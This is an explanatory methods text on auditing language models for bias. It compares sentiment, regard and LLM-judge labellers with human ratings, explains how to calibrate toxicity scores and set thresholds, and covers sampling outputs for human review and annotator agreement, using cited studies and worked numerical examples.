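Language models now read sentiment far better than word lists do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten people rate each of 501 sentences from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), then had ten language models rate the same sentences. The models' ratings differed from the human average by 0.37 points per sentence, compared with 1.18 for VADER and 1.46 for TextBlob, which both use word lists.

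Averaged over all the sentences, VADER's ratings were 0.05 points from people's, slightly closer than the typical language model's 0.07. Its errors on individual sentences were large but cancelled out. In an audit, they might not cancel out if they differed between social groups. The study compares errors by model, prompt and rating scale, not by social group, so it doesn't show whether language models would be less prone to this problem. Switching from one language model to another moved the average rating by up to 0.39 points. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by 37%, but it would not remove a bias that all three share.

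An auditor can also skip sentiment and ask a language model about bias directly. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to look for stereotypes in other models' responses. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 responses, and the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. When it labelled 200 responses a second time, it repeated 94% of its stereotype labels. This suggests that its labels vary little at random, but it doesn't rule out bias, since a biased model can make the same errors each time.

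An automated judge's scores may show a larger gap between two groups than human ratings would, even when they get the gap's direction right. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's bias ratings rose and fell with the judge's but covered a narrower range.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that noise in a text leads judges to report bias where there is none. This could distort a comparison between groups if outputs about one group contain more misspellings or informal language. An auditor can check for this by adding typing errors to some fair outputs and having the judge label them again.

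An LLM judge and a sentiment classifier can also disagree about which model is the least biased. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models on gender bias, and Flan-T5-XL was the least biased according to a Llama 3.1 70B judge but the most biased according to a sentiment classifier. Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts, because the judge scored answers to loaded questions while the classifier scored continuations of neutral templates. But some of the judge's verdicts were also odd. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan answered "They are competitive", and the judge marked this as unbiased. It marked a Llama model's longer answer, which attributed the obsession to history, society and culture, as biased, although neither answer disputes the premise.

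### Choosing between sentiment, regard and a purpose-written question

Sentiment scores suit audits of tone. When an auditor tests whether a chatbot replies more coldly to users who write in a dialect, for example, the replies may not mention any group, and a regard score needs one. VADER is free and always gives the same text the same score, but people confirmed so few of its negative labels that a language model is the better choice if the auditor can afford one.

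The regard classifier suits short sentences about the six groups it was trained on, particularly when the auditor wants to compare results with earlier audits that used it. For other groups or longer answers, people should first label a sample so the auditor can check the classifier's scores against their labels.

In most other cases, a question written for the audit is better because it can address the specific harm the audit is meant to find. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a study of gender bias in stories, asks judges which character has the higher status, whether the portrayal is stereotyped, and who the main character is. Four people answered the same questions for 100 stories. Two language-model judges matched the majority answer on status 82% and 86% of the time, but only about 70% of the time on the main character, which seems like the easiest question. The drawbacks are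 that each new question needs its own human check and the results can't be compared with older audits.

For the Syrian example, the question might be: "Does this text present Syrians as inferior, dangerous or ridiculous? Answer no if it only reports what has happened to them." Before using this question, an auditor should test it on a few dozen texts chosen to be hard to judge, such as war reports, condemnations of prejudice, and insults phrased as compliments. At least two people should answer independently before any language model does. If they often disagree, the auditor should rewrite the question before trying another judge.

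## Setting thresholds and calibrating scores

Auditors have to turn a labeller's scores into a rate for each group. Most count the outputs that score above a threshold. They could instead average the scores, but the average equals the true rate only if the labeller is calibrated, meaning that its scores behave like probabilities. For example, 70% of the texts that a calibrated labeller scores 0.7 are toxic under the reference label.

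### Testing calibration in each group

To test calibration, an auditor takes a sample of outputs that people have labelled, sorts them into bands by score, and compares the mean score in each band with the share that people called toxic. The result is a reliability table. In this invented example, the sample has 1,000 outputs about each of two groups, and both groups have the same number of outputs in each band.

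| Score band | Outputs per group | Mean score | Toxic, group A | Toxic, group B | Toxic, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 0.02 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.30 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between the mean score and the toxic share, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

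ECE = Σ (outputs in band / all outputs) × |mean score in band − toxic share in band|

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 for each group separately but zero for the two combined, because the scores are too low for group A by exactly as much as they are too high for group B. The average score is 5.7% in each group, while the true rates are 7.7% for group A and 3.7% for group B. Even with an ECE as low as 0.02, averaging the scores would hide a gap of four percentage points.

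A low expected calibration error (ECE) means little when toxic text is rare. If 2% of outputs are toxic, a program that gave every output a score of zero would have an ECE of only 0.02. The auditor should therefore compare the ECE with the size of the gap under study. The error in a group's average score can't exceed that group's ECE, so the error in the gap can't exceed the sum of the two groups' ECEs.

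*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, published in May 2026, reports expected calibration error (ECE) by group for a classifier trained on news-site comments. ECE was 0.013 overall, but 0.087 for comments mentioning white people, 0.095 for those mentioning Black people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. The paper concludes that good overall calibration hid a calibration failure on every group.

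Much of that difference may be chance. ECE adds up distances regardless of direction, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated labeller scored 100 texts, ten in each of ten bands, its ECE would still be about 0.10. In the paper's results, ECE falls almost steadily as the number of comments rises, from 0.144 with 83 comments to 0.071 with 247 and 0.039 with 566, which is roughly what sampling noise would produce. The paper's confidence intervals exclude zero, but they come from resampling the same comments, which adds the same kind of noise.

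Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE), and an auditor can check for this by simulation. For each labelled text, the auditor draws a simulated label that is toxic with probability equal to the score, then calculates the ECE from those labels. Repeating this a thousand times shows what ECE a calibrated labeller would get on a sample of that size. It also helps to report each group's mean score minus its share of toxic texts, because small samples don't inflate this difference and its sign shows whether the scores are too high or too low.

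### What a Perspective score of 0.7 means

Papers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Gehman and colleagues read a score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores by isotonic regression, a standard calibration method. Welbl and colleagues also call the scores calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated and, citing Jigsaw's documentation, report that the company normalised them against a set in which half the comments were toxic.

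Both descriptions can be correct, because a labeller is calibrated only relative to a particular collection of texts. Scores that match the frequency of toxic text in a collection where half the texts are toxic will be far too high in a collection where toxic text is rare. The description from Hartmann and colleagues is the one that matters to an auditor, since no ordinary model writes toxic text half the time.

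If the two collections differ only in prevalence, the correction is simple. "Only in prevalence" means that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in both collections, and so do harmless texts. Then, for a score from the balanced set,

odds that the text is toxic = score / (1 − score) × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

For a score of 0.7 and a prevalence of 2%, the odds are 2.33 × 0.0204, or 0.048, which is a probability of about 4.5%.

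| Score from a half-toxic set | Chance of being toxic at 2% prevalence | Chance of being toxic at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 15.5% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 84% |

When 2% of outputs are toxic, an output that scores exactly at the common threshold of 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, the same as an output picked at random. It would need to score 0.98 to have a 50% chance.

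Human labels confirm that the scores are too high, but by less than the formula implies. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) had five annotators label 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 UK election. A Perspective score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. The formula gives the same result at a prevalence of about 10%, but the true prevalence was almost certainly lower. No annotator called more than 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, even though the researchers had greatly over-represented high scores by drawing equal numbers from every score band. At the true prevalence, the formula would therefore have lowered the scores too far. It can show how large the problem can be, but calibrating the scores still requires human labels.

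In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters judged comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They labelled as toxic 37% of the comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and about half of those it scored above 0.9. The sample over-represented comments on which raters disagreed, which may have lowered both figures.

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes a score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would call the text toxic. Even if that were accurate, the average score would not estimate the share of outputs that most users would call toxic. If 30% of users called each output toxic, the average score would be 0.3, but the majority would call none of the outputs toxic.

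### Three ways to fit a calibration curve

Calibration methods use human-labelled texts to fit a curve that converts the automated labeller's scores into probabilities. The common methods differ in how flexible the curve is.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve by logistic regression. It is easiest to describe with the log-odds of the score, x = log(score / (1 − score)):

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

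Platt scaling uses the labels to estimate two numbers, a and b. The slope a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, and b shifts them all up or down. Because it has only two numbers to estimate, the method works on fairly small samples if they contain enough toxic texts. It fits poorly when the true relationship between the score and the probability that a text is toxic isn't S-shaped, for instance when a labeller gives its highest scores to harmless profanity.

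Temperature scaling keeps only the slope, dividing x by a single number, the temperature T. It needs even less data than Platt scaling and can correct a labeller that is too confident in both directions. But unlike Platt scaling, it can't learn the correction for a half-toxic set, which is a pure shift (a = 1 and b = −3.9 at 2% prevalence). At any temperature, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.7 can't be brought down to 4.5%.

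Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of toxicity never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function in which the height of each step is the share of labelled texts in that score range that are toxic. Because it assumes so little, it needs labelled texts across the whole range of scores. If only three labelled texts score above 0.9 and all three are toxic, the top step will be 100%.

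Vidgen and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a smooth Bayesian curve that also shows how uncertain each part of the fit is, and the two gave similar results. The Bayesian curve's uncertainty was greatest for scores between roughly 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most. Extra labels were helping less by the time the sample reached 1,000. On held-out tweets, recalibration reduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label, from 0.25 to 0.06. That drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because so few of the tweets were toxic that setting every score to zero would probably have brought the Brier score down to about 0.1 or less.

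None of these methods improves how a labeller ranks texts. When *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection* applied its classifier to social media posts from another dataset, the AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to random ranking. At best, recalibration could have moved all those scores close to the overall prevalence, which would accurately reflect how little the classifier could distinguish toxic posts from others.

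In the same paper, temperature scaling did not improve any of the three versions of the classifier, since the best temperature was always 1, which leaves scores unchanged. One version was trained with Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. Its ECEs were similar across groups, but only because it was badly calibrated for all of them, with an overall ECE of 0.134. Its scores for harmless comments about several groups had moved upwards, which suggests that a method that can shift scores up or down, such as Platt scaling, might have done better. The version that gave extra weight to rare groups had an ECE of about 0.26 on the 276 comments mentioning white people, three times that of the ordinary classifier and a difference too large to be explained by chance. A classifier trained for fairness therefore needs a new calibration check.

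### Reusing a curve on a new model's outputs

A labeller calibrated on one model can be miscalibrated on another that writes toxic text at a different rate. This matters because auditors are likely to want to calibrate a labeller once and reuse it on every new model. Suppose a labeller is calibrated on an old model that writes toxic text 10% of the time, and a new model does so 2% of the time. If only prevalence has changed, text from the new model with a calibrated score of 0.7 has a 30% chance of being toxic. Averaging scores from the old calibration would therefore overstate the new model's toxicity and understate its improvement.

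Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, measured this effect in simulations. They calibrated one strong and one weak labeller by Platt scaling on up to 2,000 labelled items. On the collection those items came from, even the weak labeller's calibrated scores averaged 19.7%, close to the true value of 20%, while the raw scores averaged 35.4%.

They then compared two methods for estimating the prevalence of toxic items in a new collection. The first uses the old calibration curve to convert scores to probabilities and averages them, which assumes that a given score still means the same probability of toxicity. The second, a mixture model, assumes that the distribution of scores within each group, toxic and harmless, is the same as before. It selects the prevalence that best reproduces the observed scores.

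| Labeller, and what stayed the same | True share | Averaged scores | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, spread of scores | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Weak, spread of scores | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Strong, meaning of each score | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Weak, meaning of each score | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Each method is accurate when its assumption holds. When the assumption fails, estimates from the strong labeller are off by a few points, and those from the weak labeller are useless. Averaging pulls the estimate towards the old prevalence, while the mixture model exaggerates any change in prevalence.

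Both assumptions are doubtful for a new language model. Safety training may remove open abuse but leave veiled hostility, so the remaining toxic text would score lower than before. The model may also write more refusals that quote an insult. The safest course is to label a new sample for each model. An auditor who can't do that could run both methods and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

The same bias towards the old prevalence affects comparisons between groups. If an auditor fits one calibration curve to all the outputs and the groups differ in prevalence, averaging will usually move the two estimates closer together and understate a real gap. Each group needs its own curve, or at least a separate check that the common curve fits it.

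### Calibrating small groups

Fitting a separate calibration curve for each group takes many labels. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) proposes a Bayesian method for when labels are scarce. Each group's curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than in Platt scaling. The method assumes that these numbers come from a distribution shared by all groups, so data from the other groups helps to estimate the curve for a group with few labels. It then draws many plausible curves for each group, applies them to the unlabelled items and reports the range of gaps between groups.

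Ji and colleagues wanted to measure gaps in a classifier's accuracy and error rates, but the same curves would also give each group's prevalence. They motivate the method by calculating how many labels the direct approach can require. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of the data, 20% of items in each group are positive, and the true-positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating that five-point difference to within one point, with 95% confidence, requires at least 96,000 labels. In tests on census, credit and criminal-justice data, their method consistently had lower estimation error than using the labels alone, sometimes with as few as ten labels.

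If the assumed form of the curve is wrong, this method's estimate can be biased and still look very precise, as Gao and Gronsbell (2026) point out in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*. Their alternative predicts the missing human labels with a flexible regression in each group, then averages the predictions. Because the regression always includes the labeller's score and its flag, the estimates approach the truth as the labelled sample grows, even if the shape of the regression is wrong. In two medical audits, this cut the variance by about half compared with using the labels alone, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of labels. Their method requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the data under audit.

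Borrowing information between groups is especially risky in a toxicity audit because toxic outputs can be rare. In Ji and colleagues' datasets, between 11% and 69% of items were positive. At a prevalence of 2%, there is a two-in-three chance that 20 outputs drawn at random from one group include no toxic text. That group's calibration curve would then depend mostly on the other groups' data and the starting assumptions. This would bias the audit towards concluding that the labeller treats all groups alike, when the auditor is trying to find out whether it does.

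With thousands of labels, an auditor can calibrate for many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for language-model judges, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its method, CallM, uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of the two answers' content to find kinds of comparison where the confidence is off, then corrects it. In tests on five datasets, CallM reduced the median calibration error linked to the order of the answers by about 64%, to their length by 60%, and to whether they came from the judge's own model family by 46%. The best of the other methods reduced these errors by 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average.

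CallM did better still when the researchers gave it each comparison's group, which cut errors linked to length by about another third on average. An auditor should likewise give the calibration method each output's social group rather than rely on it to infer the groups from the text. This evidence is indirect because the paper tests preferences between answers, not toxicity scores, and none of its groups are social groups. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, which had tens of thousands of human preferences. On the smallest, with 709 comparisons, errors of about 12% to 13% remained for order and model family. According to the paper, its guarantees are also weaker for rare groups.

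### Calibrated scores can still give a false gap

Calibration in every group makes averages correct, but it does not make flagged rates correct. Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs about each of two groups:

- For group A, 9,500 outputs score 0.01 and 500 score 0.21.
- For group B, 9,600 outputs score 0 and 400 score 0.5.

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups. Among outputs about group A, 95 of the low-scoring ones and 105 of the others are toxic. Among outputs about group B, none of the low-scoring ones are toxic, but half of the others are. Each group has 200 toxic outputs in total, a prevalence of 2%.

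| An output counts as toxic if it scores at least | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, an audit would report toxic text only about group B. At 0.2, it would report slightly more about group A than about group B. The average score is 2% for both groups, which is correct.

The labeller's scores are less certain for group A's texts than for the other group's, perhaps because hostility to group A is more veiled. A threshold turns that difference in certainty into a difference in flag rates. Wu and Resnick note that, in general, a threshold treats all texts on the same side of it alike, however far their scores are from it.

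### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Except in special cases, a labeller cannot be calibrated for two groups and also make errors at the same rates for both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016, and in 2017 Chouldechova published a proof of a closely related result for thresholds.

Kleinberg and colleagues' version concerns average scores. Let p be a group's prevalence, m₁ the average score of its toxic texts and m₀ the average score of its harmless texts. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the prevalence:

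p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁). If m₁ and m₀ are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the prevalence p must be too. The only exception is a perfect labeller, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which makes the fraction undefined. So when two groups differ in prevalence and the labeller is imperfect, average calibrated scores must differ between the groups for toxic texts, harmless texts, or both.

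Chouldechova's version follows from the definitions of the error rates:

false-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × true-positive rate

If toxic text is more common in one group than in the other, a labeller that catches some of it with the same imperfect precision for both groups can't also have the same false-positive and true-positive rates for both.

A bias audit measures differences in prevalence between groups. Suppose 2% of outputs about group A and 4% of those about group B are toxic, and the labeller has a true-positive rate of 80% and a precision of 62% for both groups. Its false-positive rates must then be about 1% for group A and 2% for group B. It flags 2.58% and 5.16% of the outputs, which gives the correct ratio of 2. A difference in false-positive rates is therefore not enough reason to reject a labeller.

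When a classifier's error rates are equal across groups, the measured percentage-point gap in flag rates is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), so the auditor can divide by J to recover the true gap. The auditor doesn't need both equal error rates and calibrated scores. Averaging scores requires calibration within each group, while correcting flag rates requires error rates that are equal across groups or measured separately for each.

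The theorem also doesn't guarantee equal error rates when the groups have equal prevalence. In the example with 200 toxic outputs about each group, a threshold of 0.5 flags all the toxic text about group B and none of the toxic text about group A.

### Choosing between thresholds and averages

A common threshold is easy to explain and lets auditors compare their results with earlier work, but there is no agreed value. For Perspective alone, Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* used 0.75, and Vidgen and colleagues cite 0.8 as the recommended value. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of replies on Twitter, tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.6 because it agreed best with a hand-labelled sample (95% accuracy). Accuracy is a poor guide when toxic text is rare, though, and only 3.9% of the tweets counted as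 toxic at that threshold.

It is better to compare false-positive and true-positive rates for each group at several thresholds, using labelled outputs, and pick a threshold where the false-positive rates are low and similar across groups. The auditor should choose the threshold before looking at the gap between groups, to avoid settling on whichever one gives the most striking result. Results for small groups are especially sensitive to the threshold. For example, Vidgen and colleagues found that one election candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7.

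Setting a separate threshold for each group may not correct a labeller that over-flags one group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection* chose thresholds to bring each group's error rate close to that of comments mentioning no group. On new comments, the excess error fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for those mentioning white people, and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for those mentioning Muslims. The paper attributes this to harmless comments with very high scores, such as "His skin is white like the Clintons" (0.91), which no reasonable threshold can separate from toxic ones. Separate thresholds also mean that two sentences with the same score can get different labels because they name different groups, which is hard to defend in an audit of unequal treatment.

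Confident mistakes also limit the benefit of having people review the texts a classifier is unsure about. When the classifier skipped the 30% of comments it was least sure about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but its error rate on comments mentioning white people was still 11 points above the background rate.

A sweep, which reports the gap at every threshold, shows whether the result depends on the choice of threshold. If the gap changes sign, as it does between 0.2 and 0.5 in the example, the auditor shouldn't report a direction based on the flags. A gap that keeps its sign is more reassuring, but it may still be false, because a labeller that adds a little to every score for one group will produce a gap in the same direction at almost any threshold.

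Averaging calibrated scores avoids the need for a threshold. As Vidgen and colleagues explain, 50 tweets that each have a 0.2 chance of being toxic should include about ten toxic ones, although a threshold of 0.5 would count none. The average doesn't identify which outputs are toxic, and any error in the calibration curves carries over to it. It also adds less information than one might expect from the number of scored outputs. Wu and Resnick note that, for the collection the labels came from, averaging calibrated scores gives the same expected estimate as a random sample of human labels, and the scores only narrow the confidence interval.

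If auditors have enough human labels to check the calibration curve for each group, they should report each group's average calibrated score as the main result. They should also report the share of each group's outputs flagged at one preset threshold, so that readers can compare the results with older audits. If they have too few labels to check the curves, they should use a correction that does not need calibrated scores.

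## Choosing which outputs people read and settling disagreements

Calibrating scores and measuring error rates both require reference labels from human readers, but few auditors can pay people to read every output. They have to choose which outputs people read and how to settle disagreements between readers. Either choice can create a false gap between groups, even if everyone reads carefully.

### Reading only the flagged outputs

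The design that requires the least reading has people read only the outputs that the labeller flags and count the ones they agree are toxic. In the earlier example, 2% of the 10,000 outputs about each group are toxic, but the labeller flags 258 about group A and 552 about group B. Readers confirm 160 in each set, so the false gap disappears after they have read only 810 texts.

This review also gives good estimates of the false-positive rates. Readers reject 98 flags for group A and 392 for group B, and each group must have close to 9,800 harmless outputs unless the labeller missed many harmful ones.

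Nobody reads the 40 toxic outputs per group that the labeller missed, so the toxicity rate after review is 1.6% instead of 2%. The comparison between groups is right only because the labeller misses the same number for each. If it caught 50% of the toxic text about group B instead of 80%, readers would confirm 100 outputs for that group, and the reviewed rates would be 1.0% for group B and 1.6% for group A, although the true rates are equal. The model would look more hostile to group B before the review, when the flagged rates are 4.92% for group B and 2.58% for group A, and more hostile to group A afterwards.

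Reviewing only the outputs that the classifier flagged is a good way to find false positives and collect examples, but comparing rates also requires evidence about the outputs it should have flagged but didn't.

### Drawing outputs at random

In a uniform random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the shares in the sample estimate the shares in the whole audit without any weighting. The number of texts needed to estimate a rate, with 95% confidence, is

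n = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

Estimating a false-positive rate of 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,475 non-toxic outputs per group. Estimating a rate of 1% to within the same margin takes about 380, but the auditor would learn only that the rate is between zero and 2%.

Random sampling measures misses poorly when toxic outputs are rare. At 2% prevalence, a sample of 1,500 outputs contains about 30 toxic ones, so an estimated true-positive rate of 80% would have a margin of error of 14 points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 246 toxic outputs. An auditor would have to read about 12,300 random outputs to find that many, and this audit has only 10,000 per group.

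### Sampling by group and score

A stratified sample divides the outputs by group and score, then draws from each part with a probability that the auditor chooses and records. Each text counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (label / probability of selection) / number of outputs

where the label is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose people again read 1,500 outputs per group, but this time they read everything the labeller flagged and a random selection of the rest. For group A, that means all 258 flagged outputs and 1,242 of the 9,742 others. Each text in the second set stands for 7.8 outputs. Readers should find about five toxic texts there, which together stand for the 40 that the labeller missed.

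| | Flagged only | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts read, A and B | 258 and 552 | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 1,500 |
| Toxic texts found, A and B | 160 and 160 | 30 and 30 | 165 and 164 |
| 95% margin for the gap between A and B | unknown | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

Stratifying nearly halves the margin of error for the gap but barely improves the estimate of the true-positive rate. The margin for that rate is still about 13 points because the estimate depends on the roughly five missed texts that readers happen to find.

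Dividing the unflagged outputs by score helps with this. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed texts about group A are among 742 outputs that score between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other ten are among 9,000 outputs that score lower. If people read 400 of the 742 and 842 of the 9,000, the margin for the true-positive rate falls to about 9 points with the same amount of reading.

People should read some of the lowest-scoring outputs, because a labeller may score veiled hostility near zero and they would otherwise miss those errors. If they read so few that each represents hundreds of outputs, a single toxic text could change the estimate a lot.

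Welbl and colleagues oversampled outputs with high scores and weighted the ratings in this way. If auditors don't record the selection probabilities, nobody can work out the weights later. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, warn that their method for correcting labels can fail when researchers choose the texts by undocumented rules.

Having people read the texts is affordable. If three people each spend ten seconds on every one of the 3,000 texts, the reading takes 25 hours in total and costs $300 at $12 an hour.

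### Writing the question and hiding the score

Small changes in a question's wording can change the labels a great deal. In the experiment where Sap and colleagues told some crowd workers about a tweet's dialect, every worker answered two questions about each tweet. Among workers who were not told about the dialect, 26.9% of the answers said that a tweet in African American English (AAE) was offensive to them personally, and 42.5% said that it could offend someone. This difference of nearly 16 points is larger than the effect of mentioning the dialect. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked people whether comments in *ToxiREX*, a set of labelled Reddit conversations in six languages, might be toxic, and they give this wording as one reason why people called so many of them toxic.

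The written definition should therefore specify whose reaction counts, how sure an annotator must be, and how to treat cases that automated labellers often get wrong, such as reclaimed slurs, quoted insults and refusals that repeat a racist request. Two people can test the definition on a few dozen outputs before the main work starts. Schouten and colleagues trained their student annotators on two batches of five conversations, with a feedback meeting after each.

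Researchers interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) suggest that more precise definitions lead annotators to suppress their own views to give the "right" answer. That is acceptable if the audit tests a model against a stated standard, but it undermines an audit of what the public finds offensive.

Annotators should not see the labeller's score, because a high score can sway them to agree with it. They also should not know which model wrote the text, since they may expect an older model to be ruder. Hiding the group a text is about is usually impossible, but auditors can mix the groups in random order and give every annotator the same share of each. Otherwise, a strict annotator who reads mostly texts about group B will make the model look more hostile to group B. Using separate teams adds noise even without such an imbalance. For the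 toxicity dataset in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for separate teams working on separate batches.

Annotators often need to see the prompt to judge the continuation. "They should all be thrown out" is hostile after a prompt about refugees and harmless after one about old newspapers. But annotators who see the prompt may blame the model for something offensive in it. A reasonable compromise is to show the prompt in a different colour and ask only about the continuation. If the auditor shows the prompt to people but not to the automated labeller, some of the apparent labelling errors will come from that difference.

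### Who the annotators are

One annotator is rarely enough when toxic text is rare. If an annotator wrongly labels 1% of harmless outputs toxic, those errors add almost one percentage point to a prevalence of 2%, as a classifier's false positives would. If three annotators make such errors independently and the majority decides, the false-positive rate falls to 0.03%. Three annotators per text are common, and *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether language-model judges can replace people, uses panels of that size. Finding out whether different kinds of people disagree takes many more. According to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), about 20 annotators per text are enough, and adding more helps little.

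Annotators' beliefs affect their labels more than their race does. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Participants with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful tended to rate them as more offensive (0.45). Black participants rated those posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did, 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5.

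The study found no detectable difference between Black and white participants for posts in AAE. Only about 80 of the participants were Black, so it could have missed a small difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, and conservative annotators found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive than other annotators did. An auditor who recruits a racially balanced panel may therefore still get labels that depend on the panel's politics. The second study measured each attitude with a single question, and an auditor could easily add these questions to an annotation task.

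*Annotators with Attitudes* notes that some earlier datasets contain biased labels for AAE even though their annotators worked from detailed definitions. The paper recommends including annotators who speak AAE, or who know that its typical words are not toxic in themselves, but does not test whether this reduces the bias.

Sap and colleagues showed that telling annotators about a tweet's dialect changes their labels. The effect is well established, since the researchers used different workers for each set of instructions and collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets. It is less clear which labels are better, because three quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. An auditor who compares dialects could have annotators label a random half of the texts with the dialect information and the other half without it, then report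 the gap between dialects for each half.

Readers of an audit need to know who labelled the texts and how, but most papers give too little of this information. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract such details from 1,603 language technology papers, covering 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers state how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but mention training for only 19%, annotators' language skills for 24% and published guidelines for 34%. They give less detail when annotators judged a model's outputs than when annotators built a dataset. Figures for the whole field are probably lower, because the study selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

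### What an agreement score of 0.5 means

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, but it works with any number of annotators, including when some texts lack some labels:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 outputs and each call 20 of them toxic, but only 10 outputs get that label from both. They agree on 98% of the outputs, even though each labels as non-toxic half of the outputs the other calls toxic. Alpha is 0.49, because they disagree on 2% of the outputs and would have disagreed on about 3.9% if they had assigned their toxic labels at random.

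The same alpha corresponds to more disagreement when toxic text is common than when it is rare. If each annotator called half of the outputs toxic, an alpha of 0.5 would mean that they disagreed on a quarter of them.

Agreement scores around 0.5 are normal for toxicity. Schouten and colleagues had three annotators label each comment and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha. It ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. The experts who labelled the English and Dutch comments agreed no better than the students who labelled the other languages. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' annotators only had to record what papers report, and they agreed on 79% of the answers, but their average alpha was still only 0.585. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, thresholds that few toxicity audits would meet.

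A measured gap can be correct even when alpha is only 0.5. In the example with 1,000 outputs, both annotators report a prevalence of 2% although they label different texts as toxic. The gap may be wrong if their disagreements favour one group. Comparing alpha between groups is a weak test for this, because alpha tends to be lower in the group with less toxic text even if the annotators are equally careful with both.

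Calculating the gap separately from each annotator's labels is more useful. If three annotators who read comparable samples find gaps of 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4 points, the finding hardly depends on which annotator reads the outputs, whatever the value of alpha. If they find gaps of 0, 2 and 4 points, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the result depends mostly on the choice of annotator.

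### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

Researchers used to treat disagreement as noise and remove it by taking the majority label. Xu and Jurgens's survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), describes a shift towards treating it as information about how people read a text. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the case for this view. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguous texts. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that people remained divided as more ratings came in, which noise alone could not explain.

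Removing disagreement can also make a classifier look better than it is. The team that Stanford HAI interviewed estimated each annotator's stable opinion by filtering out inconsistent answers, then tested toxicity classifiers against those opinions. The area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.95 against the majority label to at most 0.73 against individual opinions.

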